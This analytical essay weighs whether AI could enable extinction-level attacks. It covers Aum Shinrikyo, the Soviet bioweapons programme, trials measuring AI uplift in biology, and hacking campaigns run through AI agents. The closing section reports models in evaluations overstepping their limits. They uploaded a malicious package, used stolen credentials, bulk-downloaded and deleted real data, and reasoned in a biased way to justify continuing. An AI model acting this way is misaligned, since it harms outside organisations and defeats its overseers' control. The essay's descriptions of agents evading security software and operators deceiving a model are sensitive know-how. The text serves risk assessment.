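No group on record has both wanted to kill most of humanity and had a realistic chance of doing it. Two well-documented cases each come close to meeting one of these conditions. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, spent five years trying to bring on an apocalypse and killed about twenty people in its gas attacks. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, but its leaders wanted to win wars and had no interest in human extinction. AI might supply some of the capability the cult lacked, but it is harder to see how it would give a state the cult's motive.

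### What Aum wanted and what it achieved

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind former yoga teacher, founded Aum in the 1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert, later taught that only they would survive it, and eventually decided to hasten it. So even Aum was not planning for human extinction. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that the cult expected most people to die, but its own members to survive and build a better world.

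Aum Shinrikyo's wealth grew from about $4.3 million in 1989 to more than $1 billion six years later, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The subcommittee estimated that the cult had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, with far more in Russia than in Japan, and found that it had deliberately recruited scientists.

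Aum turned to mass violence after a humiliating election defeat in 1990, when Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. Asahara received about 1,700 votes out of half a million, fewer than he had followers. Aum then made repeated biological attacks, which apparently harmed nobody. Asahara's explanation for these failures was that American officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Aum's nerve gas attacks were deadlier, killing seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, as Fletcher recounts in *Aum Shinrikyo*, and 13 or 14, depending on the count, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

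### Why Aum failed

Much of the detail comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led the project.

Aum most obviously lacked practical knowledge. The head of its biological work had studied virology at graduate level but had little practical familiarity with the organisms the cult chose. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig stressed this kind of hands-on skill when he presented the findings. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved any one of its problems, several others would probably still have stopped it.

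The organisation was also badly run. Members visited an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines and bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium. They had short attention spans, and Asahara seems to have decided on a whim to revive the biological programme in 1992. About a dozen people in his inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. A Lawfare commentary on the study notes that this emphasis on secrecy and hierarchy sometimes kept the cult from using materials it could easily have obtained.

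Aum also lost time because it feared the police. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. Aum assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. But Japanese officials were reluctant to investigate a recognised religion, and no law specifically banned making poison gas. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

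That leniency let Aum act again. Investigators did not tie the cult to the Matsumoto attack until after the Tokyo subway attack, so it had almost nine months to prepare between the two. According to Bleek, failure did not discourage its members, and the lack of consequences emboldened them. That impunity ended after the subway attack, when police arrested about 400 members, including most of the leadership. In 2001, Russian police broke up a plot by some of Asahara's followers to free him, and Japan eventually executed him.

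Aum's incompetence may also have kept its members alive. Several accidentally inhaled or fell into what they had made and suffered no ill effects, but a working weapon might have killed them before it reached anyone else.

### A state with the means

The Soviet programme had few of these weaknesses. It began in the late 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates a second, more ambitious phase to about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, no country has ever run a larger or more sophisticated biological weapons programme. Its nominally civilian arm, Biopreparat, employed 50,000 people at 52 sites, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.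 Aum had about as many members, but Biopreparat's employees had proper laboratories and the backing of a superpower.

Because the work was illegal, the government guarded it even more closely than its nuclear weapons. Zilinskas mentions that a two-volume study based on interviews with senior Soviet planners in the early 1990s never uses the words "biology" or "biological". Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

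The Soviet programme was competent but still had accidents. In 1937 the deputy director of a military institute infected himself during an experiment and travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two other people and all three died, but health officials stopped the disease from spreading further. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk caused an outbreak of anthrax, and the Soviet government hid the cause. The National Security Archive recounts that American analysts found possible signs of an accident in satellite images, such as roadblocks and decontamination trucks. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

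A capable state can endanger the world by accident, but nobody then goes on to attack the survivors. In 1937 the government that employed the scientist worked to contain his disease, and survivors of a much worse leak could expect the state responsible to be trying to save itself.

The people who built the programme had ordinary motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to win political support for it, reportedly said that the Party would not pay for ten medicines but would give full support to one weapon. Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, though several of Ovchinnikov's former colleagues agreed that he cared more about influence and research money than about weapons. The KGB told the scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969. Careers, budgets and fear of an enemy can keep tens of thousands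 of people working on terrible weapons, but they don't give those people a reason to want everyone dead.

### Would a state release what could hit itself?

The Soviet record partly supports the common argument that a government would never use a contagious weapon because the disease would come back and kill its own citizens. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the military had meant to use their work. None of the scientists had clearance to see the war plans, so they could only make educated guesses, and many thought China was the likely target. Zilinskas reasons that contagious weapons would have been a poor choice against China, with no ocean to keep the disease from spreading to neighbouring countries, but they might have seemed usable against the United States.

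Fear of infecting its own people may therefore have affected which weapons the Soviet Union would use and where, but it did not stop the state from developing contagious ones. An ocean also offers little protection from a pandemic, although a nuclear war would have stopped most travel.

The same account weakens the assumption that survivors of a nuclear war would be left alone. Zilinskas describes a case for using biological weapons against Americans who had survived a nuclear exchange and, in a longer war, for also attacking the enemy's crops and livestock. Such a follow-up attack, planned by people rather than an AI, would still be limited by its aim of stopping the enemy from recovering first. A surrender would have removed most of the reason to continue.

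### Which failures AI could repair

AI seems most useful for correcting errors of knowledge. A good adviser could have told Asahara that earthquake machines were a fantasy, though he might not have listened, and could have warned his staff when their work was going wrong. Laboratory trials have begun to measure how far advice can replace practical skill.

A group with AI might need to train fewer people. This would help a cult more than it would have helped the Soviet Union, which had plenty of scientists. It would also leave fewer people who could defect, as Pasechnik did. But a smaller group would also have fewer people after the attack, when some of its members may be dead or in prison. Aum's dozen active members could not have hunted survivors across Japan, let alone the world, and a group that needed only three members because it had AI would be even less able to do so.

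It is less clear that AI would prevent arrest. A land deal first drew the attention that frightened Aum, and better science would not have helped with that. Japanese police could round up 400 people only because the rest of Japan was working normally. After an attack that killed most of the population, there might be no police left. The attackers would then be free, but RAND's study suggests they would struggle to carry on in the collapse they had caused. AI might help them avoid accidents before an attack, but it would be less able to protect them from a disease that had spread everywhere, as they intended.

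Soviet leaders lacked the wish to kill everyone, and AI doesn't obviously give a government that wish. It might weaken a government's fear of infecting its own citizens, if the government came to believe that new medicines would protect them. That could make a contagious attack more likely, but the protected citizens, perhaps hundreds of millions of them, would survive.

### Whether a capable death cult exists

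Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, doubts that human attackers pose a threat comparable to misaligned AI. He allows that engineering a pandemic that kills everyone might be easier than building artificial general intelligence. But companies spend billions of dollars a year trying to build such an AI, and he sees no comparable effort to wipe out humanity with a virus. An engineered extinction would take something like a large, competent, state-funded death cult that could keep its secret. Soares considers that a remote possibility, but he expects AI to cause extinction by default if development continues as it is.

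David Manheim, who works on biological risks, is also unconvinced that any disease could kill everyone while people were actively trying to stop it. He thinks a determined enemy with enormous resources might kill everyone by combining several kinds of attack, but it would probably have to spend a decade and billions of dollars without anybody noticing. He does not know of any such group.

The Soviet programme met nearly all of these conditions. It had money and skill, and it broke a treaty for about twenty years while foreign intelligence services badly underestimated it. Secrecy on this scale is clearly possible, at least for a government that controls the police and can tell its scientists they are defending their country. It is much harder for a cult, though Aum's legal status gave it some of the same protection. But the Soviet programme lacked the aim, so the doubts that Soares and Manheim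 raise are strongest on motive.

Soares's point about money also depends on how much an attack would cost. If AI makes expertise cheap, companies that spend billions on AI are unintentionally paying for some, but not all, of what a death cult would need. Manheim's objection that people would fight back still stands, and those people would have AI too.

### Omnicidal people and the record so far

Esvelt replies that people with the motive do exist. He says someone might conclude that the world would be better without us because they value wild nature above humanity, or because they believe that most lives contain more suffering than joy. He guesses that the mail bomber Ted Kaczynski, who wanted only to bring civilisation down, would have learned the necessary biology if he had seen a realistic way to do it.

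Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree that among eight billion people a few almost certainly want to exterminate the rest. They are more reassured by how hard it would be for one person to do this alone. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for everyone's death. Those that come closest often spare somebody. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE, a 1970s Chicago group that wanted to destroy humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term. But if AI let one person do the work of a group, the need for a shared ideology would offer less protection.

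They also discuss the view that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end suffering, and in 2023 they knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted it. Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, came close to adopting it. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes his ideology as holding that non-existence is best. Records of him consulting an AI chat application while preparing later became evidence. The explosion injured four people and apparently killed only Bartkus, as Hernandez reported in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025). He had a motive that could extend to all of humanity and some help from AI, but his attack reached only one building and its surroundings,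 and he could not act again.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics early, acknowledges how few people such attackers have killed. The deadliest terrorist attack, on September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000. By comparison, dam failures after a 1975 typhoon in China killed between 25,000 and 250,000, and the Black Death killed 75 to 200 million. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed five. Kaufman nevertheless expects the future to differ, because a catastrophic attack requires less and less skill and money, which changes who could carry one out. If he is right, people who want humanity gone for the sake of animals or nature would not appear in the historical record until they could kill everyone, because they would see no point in a smaller massacre that added to the suffering without achieving their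 aim.

This argument is hard to test, because we would have seen no sign of patient attackers so far even if there were many. The attackers we know about were not patient. Aum used weapons that didn't work, and Bartkus bombed a single clinic.

Earlier warnings also proved premature. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, in the years after Aum, several public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Peter Bergen, writing in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), finds that terrorists since 2001 have made only crude weapons of this kind. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but it never built an effective programme for such weapons. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher, whereas the gunman who killed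 49 people in an Orlando nightclub had no training from any terrorist group.

Bergen still thinks AI may change this. He cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. According to the interviews, the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had trained the group in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

The death toll might be low partly because people with the skill to carry out such attacks rarely want to. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, since someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a promising career and a lot to lose. He worries that AI will give the same ability to disturbed people who have neither the training nor the discipline.

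Some invented figures illustrate how AI could raise this risk. Suppose one person in 100 million would try to kill everyone if they could, or 80 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the skill to start a catastrophic pandemic, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If AI raises the share with that skill to one in 100, the expected number rises a hundredfold to 0.8, even though the motive is no more common. If people with the motive are currently less likely than others to have the skill, the first figure would be even smaller and the increase larger.

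Amodei thinks the best objection is that many potential killers would not bother. Most disturbed people lack the patience for an attack that takes months to prepare, and they might dislike a weapon that could infect them and couldn't be aimed at particular people. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because ideological terrorists can be patient and one person with the motive is enough. He thinks a major attack could kill millions of people or more. Ten million deaths would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive, and a lone attacker could not go after the survivors.

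## Trials of how much AI helps people with biological work

Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and science graduates, yet its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, partly because its staff lacked practical skill. Researchers can partly test whether AI would have made up for this lack of skill. They give one group an AI model and another only ordinary tools such as web search, set both the same task and compare the results. They call the gain from AI "uplift".

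### The first studies

In the early studies, people produced written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a RAND experiment published in 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 red teams (people who play the attacker) to use either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model. Judges then rated how viable each team's plan for a biological attack was. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The models dated from summer 2023, and some refused to help.

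OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse requests. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Models have improved so much since then that the results are of little use for judging today's risk, but later evidence also suggests that people who already know some biology gain more from AI.

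### Novices with questions and plans

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI had a large effect on biological work that people can do at a computer. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on hard problems from eight sets of tests, sometimes for up to 13 hours, either with several leading models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. AI multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

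The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. AI made no measurable difference on one test, in which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect this explains the result, though a mistake in the instructions also affected that test. If they are right, much of AI's help to novices is in finding the right source. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

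Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested something closer to an attack by having 527 non-experts write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 139 who worked on biology had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some participants used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only web search, and others began with web search and then revised their plans with AI. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

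The researchers counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. No biology measure showed a material gain. One panel of experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, defined as at least 100. Radiological plans did show a material gain, but it disappeared in a repeat test after Amazon added safeguards.

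The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which twenty novices planned biological work with either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Beam group scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices. Twenty people are too few to establish that, especially in a trial that compares two AI models with each other rather than with web search.

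### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Nobody in these studies had to get an experiment to work. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Luca Righetti recalls in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that it was still unclear how much this would help a novice in a laboratory. He and the nonprofit Active Site set out to measure it.

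*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to complete five harmless tasks that stood in for parts of a more worrying procedure. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

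The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant either. The difference that came closest was on a task where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so they seem to have got further before failing.

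The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outsiders had also expected more successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues give the respondents' predictions as 12% without AI and 27% with it. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes it better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

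Scientists at RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They partly disagree with the many readers who took the result as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a decision that participants made on paper before one of the tasks, where AI should have been most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

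That is a success rate of 41% at the bench, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate the novices' skill, since people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. Still, bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also answer badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift.

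### Trained biologists

Anthropic has tested its models with people who have doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or defence. In the trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026, 12 of these biologists used the model and six used only the internet. Each had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

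Plans from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors, significantly better than those from the internet-only group. Ten biologists using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 6.6. Even the best plan had two critical errors, however, and Anthropic would have regarded an average below 1.8 as notable. The model working alone averaged 4.0 over five attempts, so the biologists apparently added little, much like the novices in Zhang's study.

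In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to construct a scenario for a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model. Their median rating for uplift was two out of four, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and none gave it a four. They complained that it tended to suggest complicated solutions over simple ones and built on bad ideas without challenging them.

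In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 still fell short of its threshold for helping people create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that the field has paid too much attention to novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. He expects AI to help most in the middle of the ability range, because complete beginners fail even with good advice and the best-equipped programmes hardly need it. A skilled person may need only a few missing pieces of knowledge. Wiblin added that the level of ability at which AI helps most depends on the difficulty of the project. For something nobody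 has ever done, perhaps only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI to matter.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they can already do so much, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when combined with a state's specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

There is a little evidence from outside the trials. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. This fits Moulange's view that trained people deserve more attention, though it does not establish what the scientists intended or how much the models helped them.

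If Moulange is right, AI has so far done more to help the few people who were already capable than to add to their number. A hundredfold increase in the number of people who could start a pandemic would require enormous gains among novices, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no gains close to that size. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Why a good score may not mean success

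Tests, plans and laboratory work require different skills. Test questions are well defined, and experts often write them in technical language. In a laboratory, a novice first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to spot incorrect answers or not know what to ask next. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, and people who used AI more did not do better on the task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

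A written plan can be much better than others and still be useless. If any one of 18 errors is fatal, cutting the average number of errors per plan from 6.6 to 4.3 leaves the chance of success near zero. Further progress might make little difference until plans with no critical errors begin to appear, and then make a large one. Someone would still have to carry out the plan, and Anthropic notes that the procedure in its trial is hard for experts to perform.

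Laboratory projects also have many stages, and failure at any one can end the project. In an invented example, a novice with a 60% chance of getting through each of five stages has about an 8% chance of finishing. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 70%, the chance of finishing roughly doubles to 17%. But if bad advice from AI cuts the chance at one stage to 10%, the chance of finishing drops to about 2%, even with the other four stages at 70%. People can therefore do better with AI at nearly every stage, as they did in the Active Site trial, and still finish no more often.

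The trials leave out some difficulties a real attacker would face. Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and simplified some of the work. But trials can also underestimate the danger. Real attackers could take longer than eight weeks, learn to use AI better or use newer models. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their answers may not reflect what they can do. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

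### What still stops a lone attacker

Before the Active Site trial was published, Righetti (2025) tried to work out what such results would imply for society. His report for the research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, is about individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He writes that an attacker has to know what could cause an epidemic, have the laboratory skill to make it, and plan and carry out the operation without anyone stopping them. AI could in principle lower all three barriers.

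Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI weakens the second and third barriers. In this scenario, an extra 10% of science graduates in a trial can do the laboratory work with AI's help, and experts judge AI-assisted operational plans satisfactory. He estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack would then rise from about 89,000 to about 980,000, although the second figure could plausibly be from 200,000 to nearly five million.

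His model assumes that fewer than one in a million people in any group would attempt an attack in a given year, though it doubles the rate among people without advanced biological training once AI makes success more realistic. He gives an attack only about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic. Overall, he estimates that AI raises the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower figures.

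The Active Site trial used different tasks and found no sign of a ten-point gain in completing the core work, though it was too small to rule out a substantial one. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers know less about the operational barrier. Most evaluations, according to the article, concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the same publication that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether ignorance prevents them. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine each year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. This fits Amodei's suggestion that people with the skill rarely have the motive.

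Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people, or about 0.03% of humanity. Even his upper figure of ten million is hundreds of times smaller than the death toll of any disaster from which people doubt humanity could recover. His expected losses are higher when AI also helps attackers discover new pathogens.

### The argument from faster science

All these trials measure what happens when a person asks a model for help. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that the greater danger is AI speeding up biology as a whole. According to the essay, nobody today could make a pathogen capable of causing extinction, however skilled or malicious, because humanity doesn't know enough biology. Without AI, it might learn enough within a century. If AI compresses that century into a decade, a malicious scientist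 could have the knowledge by 2036, even if every model refuses to discuss weapons. The essay considers it impossible to advance biology in general without people also learning the dangerous parts.

Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up ordinary laboratory science. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. One improved procedure is far less than a century of progress in ten years, but finding it did not require anyone to misuse the model.

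One reply is that defensive science would speed up as well. One commenter objects that the essay assumes AI will accelerate biological research but not the systems for managing it. The commenter says that in computer security, defenders with even a short head start can use a new model to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Another commenter agrees that speeding up all of science adds to the risk, but thinks governments and companies could direct AI towards detecting and preparing for threats, which might gain a lot of time. Moulange also favours this approach, and points to vaccines, already in clinical trials, that target whole families of viruses.

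The essay argues that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant, because the ability to cause extinction would rise from zero to above zero either way. It would, but the balance still determines whether the risk is closer to one in a billion or one in ten. The essay is more persuasive about timing. Laboratories can discover something in a week that governments take years to regulate, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once. A third commenter doubts that biology resembles computer security and thinks the COVID-19 pandemic left the United States less prepared for the next one.

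The essay describes a hypothetical pathogen that spreads easily and kills everyone who catches it. RAND's arithmetic applies here too, because even such a disease would not kill the people it never reached. People who had isolated themselves would be in danger only if faster science produced something that isolation could not keep out, or if somebody went after them.

### After the first attack

None of these trials measured whether AI helps anyone attack a second time or reach people who have isolated themselves. Zhang's participants answered questions, and Active Site's participants ended with laboratory samples. Anthropic's graders assessed a procedure and a scenario. The Amazon study came closest to following a whole attack, but its plans covered only one attack, and it left out most of what an attacker might do afterwards.

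Evidence that AI helps people with biological work is therefore mainly relevant to how likely a first strike is and how many people it might kill. That still matters to survivors, because a deadlier first strike could bring humanity closer to the point at which, by Luisa Rodriguez's estimates, bad harvests might kill everyone who was left. But the trials did not test whether AI makes attackers better at surviving a collapse or at acting again afterwards, and a follow-up attack depends on both.

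If a first strike released an organism that persisted indefinitely, the organism could keep threatening survivors without a second strike, even if the attackers were all dead. Moulange regards one such organism, which nobody has yet made, as an extinction-level concern. When he spoke to Wiblin, the usual estimate was that it was at least ten years away, though some leading biologists worried that AI could bring it closer.

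Anyone pursuing survivors with any other weapon would face conditions opposite to those in the trials. The AI group in Active Site's trial had electricity, fresh supplies, a safe building and working AI models for eight weeks, and about 95% of its members still did not complete the core tasks. Attackers in the ruins of a society might be far more skilled, but they would have to find or replace all of these things themselves.

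## Hacking campaigns run by people through AI agents

Spies and criminals who hack computer networks, unlike the participants in the laboratory trials, routinely attack again after a defender notices them. Since 2025, some have handed much of the work to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long series of actions. These campaigns are the best real-world evidence on whether AI lets a few people keep attacking many targets and adapt when the targets respond.

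### Thirty targets and a few approvals

In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

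Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work of getting into systems and taking data out. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the next step. In another, two to six hours of AI work required five to 20 minutes from a person. That is very roughly one minute of human attention for every 20 to 30 minutes of AI work, so one operator could in principle supervise about twenty such jobs at once.

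The agents also kept track of each intrusion over several days, so the operators could stop and resume without reconstructing what had happened. The AI's records made handoffs between operators easy, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Aum Shinrikyo, with about a dozen people carrying out its attacks, had far less capacity to run many efforts at once.

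Errors slowed the campaign. The AI often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operators had misled the model about the purpose of the work, but their persistent activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then banned their accounts and warned the victims over the following ten days.

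### Adapting to the defence

Anyone pursuing survivors would have to cope with targets that learn and hide. The closest parallel so far is a Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, defence bodies, embassies and military suppliers in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Public reporting links it to a group known as Midnight Blizzard.

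The Russian group used AI at every stage. When security software detected the group's tools, AI agents rebuilt them until the software no longer detected them, and the tools went back into use. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority.

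Detecting an attack used to give defenders time, because attackers had to build new tools by hand. Anthropic now thinks capable attackers can recover faster than defenders respond, "at least in theory". Defenders can automate too, and Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the 2025 campaign.

Smaller groups have run similar operations. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. Thirteen of its agents collected documents on a schedule, and parts of the operation kept running while members were away. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also took steps to get back in if a victim restored its systems. The campaign ran for a month on AI access stolen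 from paying customers, so banning an attacker's account offers only partial protection.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often such campaigns happen. More is probably technically possible than these cases show, since none of the hackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

The hackers' motives limit the comparison more. A spy wants victims who keep working and writing emails, and an extortionist wants victims who can pay. Both come back because the victim is still useful to them. Someone who wanted every survivor dead would have to keep going as the targets became fewer, poorer and harder to reach, and would gain nothing except their deaths.

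### Break-ins that nobody ordered

During 2026, AI models also broke into real organisations without anyone intending it. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and added a fourth in September, when it published a much fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

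The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. After its first attempts to set up an account failed, the model found another way and uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later reran parts of the episode, stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

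Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic describes the underlying problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

The other two cases are more mixed. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped as soon as it concluded the accounts were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

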